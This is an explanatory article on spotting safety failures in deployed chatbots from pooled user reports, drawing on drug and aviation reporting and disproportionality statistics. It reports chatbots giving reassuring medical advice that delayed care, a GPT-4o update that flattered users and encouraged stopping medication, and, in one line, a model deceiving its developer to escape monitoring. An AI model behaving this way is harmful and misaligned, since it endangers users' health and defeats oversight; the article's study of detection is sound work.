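# Detecting safety failures in deployed AI systems from aggregated user reports

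## What user reports are and what a pattern in them means

A user report is an account of something an AI system did wrong or harmfully, from someone who used the system or was affected by it. Developers test their systems before release, but people use them in ways nobody tested, and some faults are discovered only because users complain. A single complaint is weak evidence of a fault, but many similar complaints about the same system can be much stronger evidence. Reporting schemes for medicines and aviation have relied on this principle for decades, and in recent years researchers have proposed similar schemes for chatbots and other AI products.

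A 63-year-old man in Switzerland had brief episodes of double vision in the days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who had treated him called them harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if they returned. When they did, he instead asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance could follow such a procedure. ChatGPT said that it could, that he should inform his physician, and that in most cases it passed on its own within a short time. He stayed at home until a third episode about 24 hours later, when he called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting damage. The case report by Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) attributes the delay to ChatGPT in its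 title, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*.

One case cannot support that conclusion. The specialist had offered false reassurance before ChatGPT did, and the patient, who already suspected a stroke, was hoping for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. The wording of his question also mattered. When the doctors asked ChatGPT directly whether the disturbances could be a stroke, it advised against delaying care. A careful physician would have raised the possibility unprompted, and it is fair to expect the same of a chatbot. But one transcript cannot show whether ChatGPT usually fails to do so or failed only this time.

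It also can't show what the man would have done without a chatbot. Strokes go unrecognised even when no chatbot is involved. In *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke*, a study of a single Japanese hospital, physicians failed to diagnose the stroke and begin treatment at first contact in 49 of 408 patients (12.0%). There are also stories of chatbots helping, such as TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, in which a family credits ChatGPT with getting the father treated.

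If fifty people send in accounts like the Swiss patient's, explanations specific to his case become much less plausible, since it is unlikely that all fifty had a mistaken specialist and asked a leading question. All fifty did use the same system. Their accounts can also help locate the problem, for instance by showing that the answers are wrong about double vision but not about chest pain, or only since a certain date, and an engineer can then try to reproduce it. But the same newspaper story may have prompted all fifty reports. Even if the reports are honest and independent, their number doesn't show how often the system fails. Fifty bad answers in a thousand such conversations would be a disaster, while fifty in ten million might be fewer than a good doctor would give. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) therefore infers only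 that, when similar reports accumulate, there may be an underlying problem that requires action.

### Signals, incidents and near misses

In drug safety, the fifty accounts would be called a signal, meaning a pattern in reports that is strong enough to justify investigation but does not prove a cause. UMC's *What is a signal?*, from the centre that works with the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, describes a signal as "essentially only a hypothesis", usually based on more than one report. The definition in the European Medicines Agency's *Safety signal* likewise requires only that a medicine may have caused the event and that the information warrants further investigation.

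Whether a group of similar reports counts as a pattern depends on the background rate, which is how often the same harm or complaint would occur if the system were not at fault. Fifty complaints about missed strokes in one month mean far more if the usual number is two than if it is forty-five.

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or nearly did, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. One incident may produce several reports (from the patient, his wife and his doctor, say) or none, and a report may describe something that was not a failure. Laws and databases also define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts both alleged harms and near harms. The European Union's AI Act limits "serious incident"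 to harm that has happened, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, includes a few events that precede any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The Swiss patient's day at home would qualify for the database. It would probably not be a serious incident under the EU's definition, since he recovered fully, although another patient given the same answer might not recover fully.

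### How failures turn into reports

The number of reports that a recipient can expect in a given period depends on five quantities:

expected reports = uses × failure rate × chance the user notices × chance the user reports + mistaken reports

or, in symbols,

*R* = *U* × *f* × *n* × *r* + *M*

Here *U* is the number of uses and *f* is the share of uses in which the system fails. Users notice a share *n* of those failures and report a share *r* of the ones they notice. *M* is the number of reports that arrive although the system did nothing wrong. The number of uses (or users) is the denominator of the failure rate. Under-reporting is the gap between the number of failures that happen, *U* × *f*, and the number that users report.

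The gap first appears at *n*. When the Swiss patient's doctors later asked him about ChatGPT's answer, he called it a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". He had spent a day at home with a warning sign of stroke and still saw nothing to complain about. Users have trouble noticing bad advice that sounds good, and those who never learn the right diagnosis may never notice it.

The next loss, at *r*, can be large even among professionals. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a hospital system in which physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The physicians could comment on each draft within the app. They did so in 467 of 50,123 consultations (0.93%), and 415 of the 470 physicians never commented. A physician can correct an error without telling anyone, so the lack of a comment doesn't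 show that a note was sound. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the patient-safety researcher Raj Ratwani says his organisation's evaluations of such drafts found multiple errors in each encounter. His evaluations and the physicians' comments come from different settings, so one figure can't simply be divided by the other, but a comment rate below 1% is compatible with errors in most notes.

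The same data show that *r* varies between users. A single physician sent 151 of the 467 comments. A cluster of 67 complaints about sleep medicine appears to reflect one sleep specialist who wrote often, so the researchers do not infer that the software is especially bad at sleep medicine. They are more interested in a cluster of 72 complaints about wrong drug names, doses and instructions, but they treat even these only as signals that problems exist and do not estimate the risk.

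A small invented example shows how much a bare count conceals. A chatbot handles a million conversations about symptoms in a month and gives dangerously reassuring advice in one of every thousand. Users notice a fifth of these failures and report a twentieth of those they notice. That makes ten reports, and two mistaken ones bring the total to twelve. The next month there are twenty-two. Any one of five changes would account for the rise:

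| What changed | Uses | Failure rate | Chance of noticing | Chance of reporting | Mistaken reports | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first month) | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 2 | 12 |
| More people use it | 2,000,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 2 | 22 |
| It fails more often | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 20% | 5% | 2 | 22 |
| Users have learned what to look for | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 40% | 5% | 2 | 22 |
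| The complaint form is easier to find | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 2 | 22 |
| A news story prompts unfounded complaints | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 12 | 22 |

Only the doubled failure rate means that the chatbot has become worse. Doubled use also doubles the number of people it misleads, which may be reason enough to act, but there is no new fault to look for. The count can also stay the same while the chatbot gets worse. If the failure rate doubles in the month that a redesign hides the complaint form and halves reporting, twelve reports arrive as before. The count also varies by chance, so a month with twelve expected reports may easily bring eight or sixteen.

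Estimating the number of failures from the number of reports is no easier. It requires subtracting the mistaken reports and dividing the rest by the share of failures that users report. If users report one failure in a hundred, ten genuine reports imply a thousand failures. If they report one in a thousand, the same ten imply ten thousand. City governments have the same difficulty with fallen trees and broken pipes, because a neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), a study of complaints in New York and Chicago, found that some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. The study could separate reporting from need because several residents often report the same tree, and the rate of duplicate reports shows how readily people there complain.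 A private conversation with a chatbot usually has only one witness, so this method mostly can't be used.

Knowing the denominator would remove one of the unknowns. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that regulators can count self-driving car crashes per million miles. Medical AI has no agreed equivalent. The denominator could be every output of the model, every clinical decision it informed, or every patient encounter in which it was running, and each choice would give a different rate for the same harms. The useful denominator for the Swiss case would be narrower than any of these, covering only conversations in which someone describes symptoms that need urgent care. Dividing by the total number of ChatGPT users would make almost any failure look negligible.

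The formula is a simplification. Mistaken reports also tend to increase with use, and some failures are much easier to notice than others, so the formula works best for one kind of failure at a time.

### Why testing leaves failures to find

User reports matter because developers cannot find every failure before release. Sidhu and colleagues observe that tests before release check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions. The failures of a general-purpose model are hard to anticipate because people use it for almost any task. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) concludes that audits before release may not prevent every incident, given the variety of settings and of people affected. Other firms then adapt the model to their own products, and *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, points out that this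 can unintentionally weaken its safety features. Tests can also miss failures because they are rare, since a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand conversations will probably not occur in a test of ten thousand.

Some failures appear only in long conversations. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice received the year before. According to the complaint, as Quartz (2026) reported it, he consulted ChatGPT for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure, and it advised him to rest in a recliner and seek professional help only after eight to ten more episodes. He ended up in intensive care with a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries of the lungs. Small (2026), in *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*, writes that the chatbot at first recommended that he see a doctor but later stopped. If these allegations are right, a test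 made up of single questions could have recorded the sound early advice and passed the model. Researchers call this delayed escalation, and they can measure how often a system does it, but only in the conversations they think to try.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that newer versions are better at recognising when a user needs a doctor. The second point may well be true, but a system that keeps changing also makes user reports harder to interpret. An update can fix a fault before anyone has finished investigating it, or introduce one that earlier tests could not have caught. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. A report is therefore much more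 useful if it records the date and the version.

### Who receives the reports

Dai, Raji and colleagues distinguish reporting schemes by who runs them. The first party is the company that operates the AI system, the second party is an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, and the third party is an outside body, such as a regulator or a charity. The difference matters because each party can see different terms of the formula.

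A company knows how many people use its product and when it changed the model, and it can often examine the conversation behind a complaint. It can also fix the fault. But it may prefer to ignore what the reports show or keep the findings to itself. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) notes that even well-meaning users find it difficult to notify developers of a flaw, and harder still to get it addressed.

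The hospital in the scribe study could count its own 50,123 consultations, which gave it a denominator for its own physicians only. It could not change the software, but it could tell physicians when to distrust the drafts and take the evidence to the vendor as a customer.

An outside body usually has little besides the reports, but it can apply pressure through publicity or the courts and publish information a company would rather withhold. Several such bodies already run incident databases, which catalogue separate events across many AI systems, mostly from news stories and public submissions. Dai, Raji and colleagues advocate something narrower called aggregated individual reporting (AIR), a scheme for collecting individual reports about one named system, analysing them together over time and acting on the result. Any of the three parties could run one. As of June 2026, the researchers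 knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

In the meantime, complaints go wherever the affected person happens to take them. Winters went to court, the Swiss patient's doctors wrote to a medical journal, and users who disliked the GPT-4o update posted on social media. So there may be fifty similar complaints without any one recipient having more than a few.

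## Safety reporting in medicine, aviation and other industries since the 1960s

Thalidomide's harms were also hard to detect because similar cases were scattered among many doctors. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and it stayed on sale for four years. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By the usual estimate, about 10,000 children were born with shortened or missing limbs and other defects. Each obstetrician saw only a few of them, and neither West Germany nor Britain had an office that collected such cases.

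In December 1961 *The Lancet* printed a short letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He wrote that about 1.5% of all babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he was seeing severe ones in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He asked whether other readers had noticed the same. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had also traced similar cases to the drug, and its makers had begun to withdraw it shortly before the letter appeared.

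McBride had a group of similar cases, a drug common to all of them and a background rate for comparison. It also helped that such limb defects were otherwise so rare that a handful in one practice could hardly be chance. A handful of stroke patients who reached hospital too late would have stood out much less.

Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. The next year its chairman, Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor and dentist in the country, asking them to report any condition in a patient that might be the result of a drug. They reported on prepaid yellow cards, and the scheme is still called the Yellow Card. Doctors could report a suspicion without showing that the drug was to blame, a system known as spontaneous reporting. The committee promised to keep the reports confidential, and the health authorities promised never to use them for discipline, which mattered because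 the doctor reporting a reaction had usually prescribed the drug. The World Health Organization began to pool national reports in 1968, and statistical screening of the accumulated reports followed in the 1990s. British patients have been able to submit their own reports since 2005.

### TWA 514 and the choice of NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that there was no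 system for telling pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, started a voluntary reporting programme within five months of the crash. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the American private pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", so it asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA does aviation research but has no power over airlines or pilots. It also had its own reason to accept, because a steady supply of reports would help its researchers study how people make errors (*Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*).

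The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it. To keep the two apart, NASA does not let ASRS analysts, researchers or managers hold jobs with the FAA or an airline at the same time.

### One report's path through ASRS

Suppose a first officer taxiing at Los Angeles in heavy rain turns towards pavement that is closed to aircraft, and stops in time. Nobody is hurt and perhaps nobody outside the cockpit has noticed, but she may have broken a rule. She can report the event to NASA online or on paper, though most likely she will fill in her airline's own safety form, which the airline will forward. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing on the paperwork the system creates, NASA expects 126,000 reports a year, with 107,100 coming from airlines and only 240 on paper. Anyone may report, including controllers, mechanics, flight attendants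 and drone operators, but airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the reports in February 2026.

Her protection comes from the FAA and has two parts. The FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. If it learns of the event some other way, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence provided that she meets four conditions. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets them out:

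- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unfit to hold her licence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a written report within ten days of the event, or of the day when she learned of it or should have.

Confidentiality has exceptions too. If a report describes an accident, NASA forwards it, with the reporter's name attached, to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. NASA also forwards reports of crimes, with names, to the FAA and the Justice Department. ASRS is thus a system for hazards, mistakes and near misses, while other agencies handle accidents.

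At the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), two analysts screen each report within five working days. Most of the analysts are retired or active pilots, controllers and mechanics. If several people report the same event, such as a captain and a ground controller, the analysts combine their accounts into one record so that the event is counted only once. Every report gets a rough category, and the analysts choose some for full study. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports end up in the ASRS database.

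When a pilot files a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), an analyst may telephone her to ask what she could see from the cockpit and what the controller had told her. Her name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. Once the analysis is done, NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it to her and keeps no copy, so it can't contact her with later questions. The strip is her proof to the FAA that she reported in time. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, analysts also remove other identifying details and code the event in a standard vocabulary. Colleagues check the coding, the record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original report. According to the FAA, NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality as of 2021.

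When a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to act, without naming those involved or waiting for the report to enter the database. It sends a bulletin for urgent hazards and a notice marked "For Your Information" for less urgent ones, but it can't order the recipient to act. In 2023 it sent such a notice about taxiway markings and signs at Los Angeles. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather. It said it would enlarge the painted X on the closed pavement and move it nearer the runway edge. Another notice that year concerned two charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA said it would correct them.

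By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. A single clear report can be enough for an alert when the hazard is a painted line or a printed chart, because someone can go and look at it.

### Why ASRS cannot give frequencies

None of these numbers measures how often things go wrong in the air. NASA states that its reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cites that statement in explaining why it applies the same rule to AI. The FAA similarly advises that ASRS information "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", although it may be very effective for identifying hazards.

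People decide for themselves whether to report to ASRS. Some have never heard of it, and motives for reporting differ between jobs. The waiver of penalties may also skew the collection, since a pilot who has broken a rule has more to gain from filing than one who has only seen something odd. The FAA believes that filing for the waiver has become less common as trust in the programme has grown. No one checks most accounts, and even senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders show. A study of rejected take-offs published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1993) used ASRS reports to identify causes, but included a warning that the reports were a non-random sample with known and unknown biases.

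Report totals are a misleading measure of safety. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, but flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. The yearly total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, probably because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet and sharply reduced *U*, the number of uses.

It is hard to say how much good the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has done. NASA says it contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars idle conversation during critical phases of flight, and played a key part in crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to question one another. Both changes were substantial, and ASRS alerts have also led to many small repairs. But NASA acknowledges that the accidents prevented are unknowable, and ASRS was never the only source of safety improvements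 in aviation.

### Duties to report, and channels open to everyone

Many industries require reports of the worst events rather than relying on goodwill. American law requires makers of medical devices to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from device manufacturers that are required to report.

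A duty to report can also change how companies behave. In research that Wei and Heim cite, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where firms had to report data breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practices. But the duty covers only what the law defines as reportable. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this gap, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, for the same reasons that apply to other user reports. Car makers facing unclear rules told the US road safety regulator that defects did not exist or were unrelated to safety, and one of them later recalled its cars for the same faults. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also write less down,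 which leaves less to report.

Other systems accept reports from anyone. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have run jointly since 1990, takes reports of any health problem after a vaccination from patients, parents, doctors and manufacturers. Doctors and manufacturers must by law report some of these events, but nobody has to show that the vaccine caused them. VAERS can therefore pick up reactions that no one expected. It also collects coincidences, because when millions of people receive a vaccine, some of them will have a heart attack the next day for unrelated reasons. CDC and FDA staff can compare the reports with background rates, but the data are public, and people who skip that comparison have repeatedly presented the raw number of reported deaths as the number that vaccines caused.

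The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which began taking complaints in 2011, was set up to forward each complaint to the company, expect an answer, generally within 15 days, and publish the complaint without the customer's name. The hope of a remedy, such as a refund of a wrongly charged fee, gives people a reason to report that neither the Yellow Card nor ASRS can offer. But a company can refund a thousand customers one at a time and leave the faulty fee in place. Noticing that the complaints are about the same fee requires someone to read them together, which is the purpose of aggregated individual reporting but is not needed to resolve each complaint.

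### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power and dams to pesticides and healthcare, and described the systems along seven dimensions. One is the policy goal, which is either learning how to prevent the next failure or holding someone accountable for the last one. The others are who reports to whom; whether the subject is safety, security or people's rights; how far the risk has gone, from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm; whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory; who gets to know the reporter's identity; and what the recipient does afterwards. On these dimensions, five of the systems described above look like this:

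| | Yellow Card | ASRS | Device makers' reports | VAERS | Consumer finance complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning | Mainly accountability | Learning | Accountability to each customer |
| Who reports to whom | Doctors, patients and companies to the drug regulator | Aviation staff to NASA | Manufacturers to the FDA | Anyone to the CDC and FDA | Customers to the regulator, which forwards to the company |
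| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety | Rights, mostly about money |
| How far the risk has gone | Suspected harm | Hazards and near misses | Harm, and malfunctions that could cause it | Any health problem after vaccination | Alleged harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary for doctors and patients | Voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary for the public, partly mandatory for doctors and makers | Voluntary for customers |
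| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Confidential, then erased | Known to the regulator | Confidential | Known to the company, not published |
| What follows | Analysis, warnings, changes to the drug's approved use | Alerts, studies, public database | Inspection, recall | Analysis, investigation | Company's answer, publication |

A system's goal, shown in the first row, largely determines the other rows. A system meant for learning depends on people describing mistakes that nobody else saw, and they won't do that if the recipient can fine them. A system meant to hold companies accountable requires names, evidence that can withstand a challenge, and a recipient with the power to punish. Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare for this reason, and suggest building separate ones. They also point out that a regulator may not want to hear about failures that reflect badly on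 its own work, which is another argument for an outside body like NASA.

The Yellow Card doesn't quite fit this pattern, because doctors report to it even though a regulator runs it. This is probably because they are mostly reporting problems with someone else's product, and the regulator's power over the manufacturer gives them a reason to report. An ASRS reporter, by contrast, is often describing her own error to a body funded by the agency that licenses her. The early promise not to discipline doctors was still sensible. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court.

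### Who hears about a failure

Under-reporting is worse in some fields than in others. A study of commercial aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, which Wei and Heim also cite, estimated that 91% of the collisions were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the air traffic organisation alone supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Several people have a chance to notice and report a bird strike, since the crew may hear it, a controller may see it and a mechanic may find the dent. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is harder to detect because it leaves no such physical evidence and usually has only one witness.

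In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the seller or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time (some told more than one). A public office that waits for complaints about AI would therefore miss most of them. ChatGPT's seller and developer are the same company, but if a bank's chatbot runs on another firm's model, customers will complain to the bank, and the developer may never find out.

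Reports can still reach other organizations if someone arranges to share them. Some airlines, for example, forward their employees' reports to NASA. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes calls about both oil spills and railway accidents and passes each to the right agency. In American cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

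### Should AI copy ASRS?

People who propose incident reporting for AI often take aviation as their model, with good reason. An AI company that discovers a dangerous fault can fix its own model and warn only its own staff, as United did in 1974, even though rival models may well have the same fault. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that prompts which defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. Engineers at these companies see failures that outsiders don't, and might report them to a body that could neither punish them nor tell their employer. That body would also receive reports of near misses, which duties to report serious harm generally leave out. It could start work before new safety rules are written, since its job is to find out what goes wrong. Such a system is also cheap to run. NASA puts the cost of processing reports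 for ASRS at about $3 million a year, or some $24 for each report it expects.

A similar reporting system may not achieve the same result in another industry. NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for American railways, with nearly the same forms and the same promise of confidentiality. By 2022 only 23 of about 800 railroad companies had joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. C3RS is expected to receive about 4,000 reports a year. NASA gives its cost as about $3 million, the same as for the aviation programme, which works out at about $750 per rail report.

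This may be largely because the FAA protects pilots whichever airline they work for, while train drivers' protection depends on an agreement between their railroad and the Federal Railroad Administration. The agreement can include a promise by the railroad not to discipline them. Drivers whose railroad has no such agreement cannot take part. AI engineers are in the same position as train drivers, or a worse one, because they hold no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend. Their protection would have to come from their employers or from legislation.

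Wei and Heim have further doubts, starting with competition. AI developers have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data, and they may fear that a report will help a rival or lead to a lawsuit. Competing airlines use the same airports and many of the same aircraft, so a hazard that one reveals usually threatens them all, whereas a report about a chatbot may expose a weakness in only one company's product. This is a serious objection to a scheme that relies on developers to send the reports, but less so to one that relies on users, who can describe what a chatbot told them without permission. Checking their accounts may still require the company's records.

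Chatbot users also do not share a profession, as pilots do. Pilots have common training and vocabulary, and NASA can hire retired pilots to read their reports. Even so, the FAA maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for different aviation jobs, and it runs some of its programmes in partnership with unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Most chatbot users have broken no rule, so a waiver of penalties would not encourage them to report. They may still want confidentiality because the conversation was about their health or marriage.

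The harms are also spread over many fields. A wrong dose, a bad tax answer and an invented court case need different experts to judge them, and no single agency oversees medicine, tax and the courts. This matters less when the failures come from one model, because its developer can act on all three. Responding to an alert is the harder problem. Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and not easily fixed in the model itself. The airport could paint a larger X and see that it was there. A developer who retrains a model may only have made the bad answer less likely, and has to measure whether it still occurs and how often, which ASRS was not built to do.

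Several practices from aviation reporting would transfer easily to AI, such as sending reports to an independent body, calling reporters back and merging duplicate accounts. Some are already in use. Kumar and colleagues, who catalogue failures of AI agents, merged 602 candidate entries into 487 records and refuse to calculate failure rates from them. Immunity for reporters is useful mainly to employees. For everyone else, the Yellow Card is a closer precedent, because the reporter describes harm from a product that somebody else made. For its first four decades, though, the cards were filled in by health professionals, who were trained to tell an unexpected reaction from the ordinary course of an illness. Someone whom a chatbot has told to wait until morning before seeking care has to make that judgement alone.

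## Statistical screening of drug reports from the 1990s

A doctor who reports a suspected drug reaction on a yellow card is thinking about one patient, so it is the regulator who must compare the reports. By the 1990s there were too many for people to read. The FDA's database of drug reports dates from 1969, and reporting increased markedly after a revision in 1997, according to Sakaeda, Tamon and colleagues (2013) in *Data Mining of the Public Version of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting*. The World Health Organization's database received more than 2.7 million new reports in 2019 alone, according to Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*. At one minute per report, one person would need about 25 working years to read that year's reports, and could easily miss a pattern whose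 cases arrived many months apart.

Regulators can count the reports about a drug, but they usually lack the denominator, the number of people who took it. Statisticians therefore compared reports with other reports. They looked for disproportionality, which means that one kind of complaint makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. For example, if liver failure makes up 1% of all the reports in a database but 5% of the reports about one drug, that drug deserves a closer look.

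### The two-by-two table

Here is an invented example. A company has 400 user reports about the new version of its chatbot and 2,000 about older versions. It wants to know whether the new version is more inclined to tell people to wait when they need emergency care, so it sorts the reports into four groups:

| | "Told to wait in an emergency" | All other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | *a* = 12 | *b* = 388 | 400 |
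| Older versions | *c* = 20 | *d* = 1,980 | 2,000 |

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, divided one share by the other:

PRR = [*a*/(*a*+*b*)] / [*c*/(*c*+*d*)]

The complaint makes up 3% of the reports about the new version and 1% of the reports about older ones, so the proportional reporting ratio is 3.0. The reporting odds ratio is *a*/*b* divided by *c*/*d*, or *ad*/*bc*, which is 3.06 here. The two measures nearly agree because the complaint is rare in both rows, and they would differ more if it were common.

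A ratio of 3 could still be luck. Of the 2,400 reports, 32 are about waiting, so 400 reports picked at random would contain 5.3 of them on average, and the new version has 12. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the whole table departs from what chance would produce:

χ² = *N*(*ad* − *bc*)² / [(*a*+*b*)(*c*+*d*)(*a*+*c*)(*b*+*d*)]

where *N* is the total number of reports. The result is about 10.1, or 8.7 with the continuity correction, which allows for the fact that reports come in whole numbers. If the version made no difference, a value of 4 or more would turn up about once in twenty tables.

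Evans and colleagues set three minimum criteria for a signal: a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared of at least 4, and at least three reports. The new chatbot meets all of them. Another common rule requires three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio that lies above 1. The chatbot also meets this rule, with an interval of about 1.5 to 6.1.

EMA, the European regulator, calls such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting", because a signal in the full sense requires human judgement. Staff check whether the side effect is already known, then read the individual reports to see whether they are of decent quality, resemble one another and suggest that the drug was the cause (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*).

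The reading is necessary because many flags do not reveal a new side effect. Evans and colleagues tried their rule on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the Yellow Card database. It flagged 481 drug-reaction pairs for the years 1996 to 1998. Doctors already knew of 70% of these reactions, which is good evidence that the method detects real effects. Another 13% were probably due to the disease being treated. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, for instance, so pancreatitis will appear in the reports about almost any diabetes drug. The remaining 17%, or about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation.

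### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio removes two of the difficulties with bare counts, because some terms of the formula for expected reports cancel out. If twice as many people use the new version, *a* and *b* both double and their ratio stays the same. The same goes for a complaint form that is easier to find. Some failures are harder to notice than others, but if that is equally true of both versions, it affects *a* and *c* alike and also cancels. Leaving aside chance and mistaken reports, what remains is

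*ad*/*bc* = (change in the rate of bad emergency advice) ÷ (change in the rate of all other failures)

where each change is the new version's rate divided by the old one's.

A complaint's proportional reporting ratio (PRR) can rise because other complaints have become rarer. Suppose the new version of a chatbot has had 1.2 million conversations and the older ones 2 million. With both, people complained about being told to wait in an emergency once in every 100,000 conversations, but other complaints fell from 99 per 100,000 with the older versions to 32 with the new one. The new version would have a PRR of about 3 for being told to wait because it had improved at everything else. The company could check this quickly, since it knows how many conversations it has hosted, but a regulator with only the reports could not.

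The PRR can also fail to reveal a real fault. If every version of a chatbot gives the same bad advice equally often, and nothing else has changed, the PRR is 1 however dangerous the advice is. Comparing with other companies' chatbots might reveal the fault, unless they share it. Drug regulators face the same choice of comparison group. As Cutroneo and colleagues point out, a cancer drug that damages the heart may stand out against the whole database but look ordinary beside other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. They recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower groups as a check.

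A PRR of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the new version is three times as dangerous, or even that it is worse than a product with a PRR of 2. Cutroneo and colleagues found only moderate to weak agreement between these ratios and the relative risks measured in proper studies. They also cite a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link or compared the safety of drugs from reports alone.

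### Small counts and shrinkage

Ratios of observed to expected reports are very unstable when they are based on only a few reports. If chance alone would produce 0.02 reports of a rare reaction to a drug, a single report makes the observed number 50 times the expected one. A large database contains many such drug-reaction pairs. Among 10,000 of them, about 200 would have at least one report by chance, and all 200 would rank above a pair with 100 reports where 25 were expected, which is far more worrying but has a ratio of only 4.

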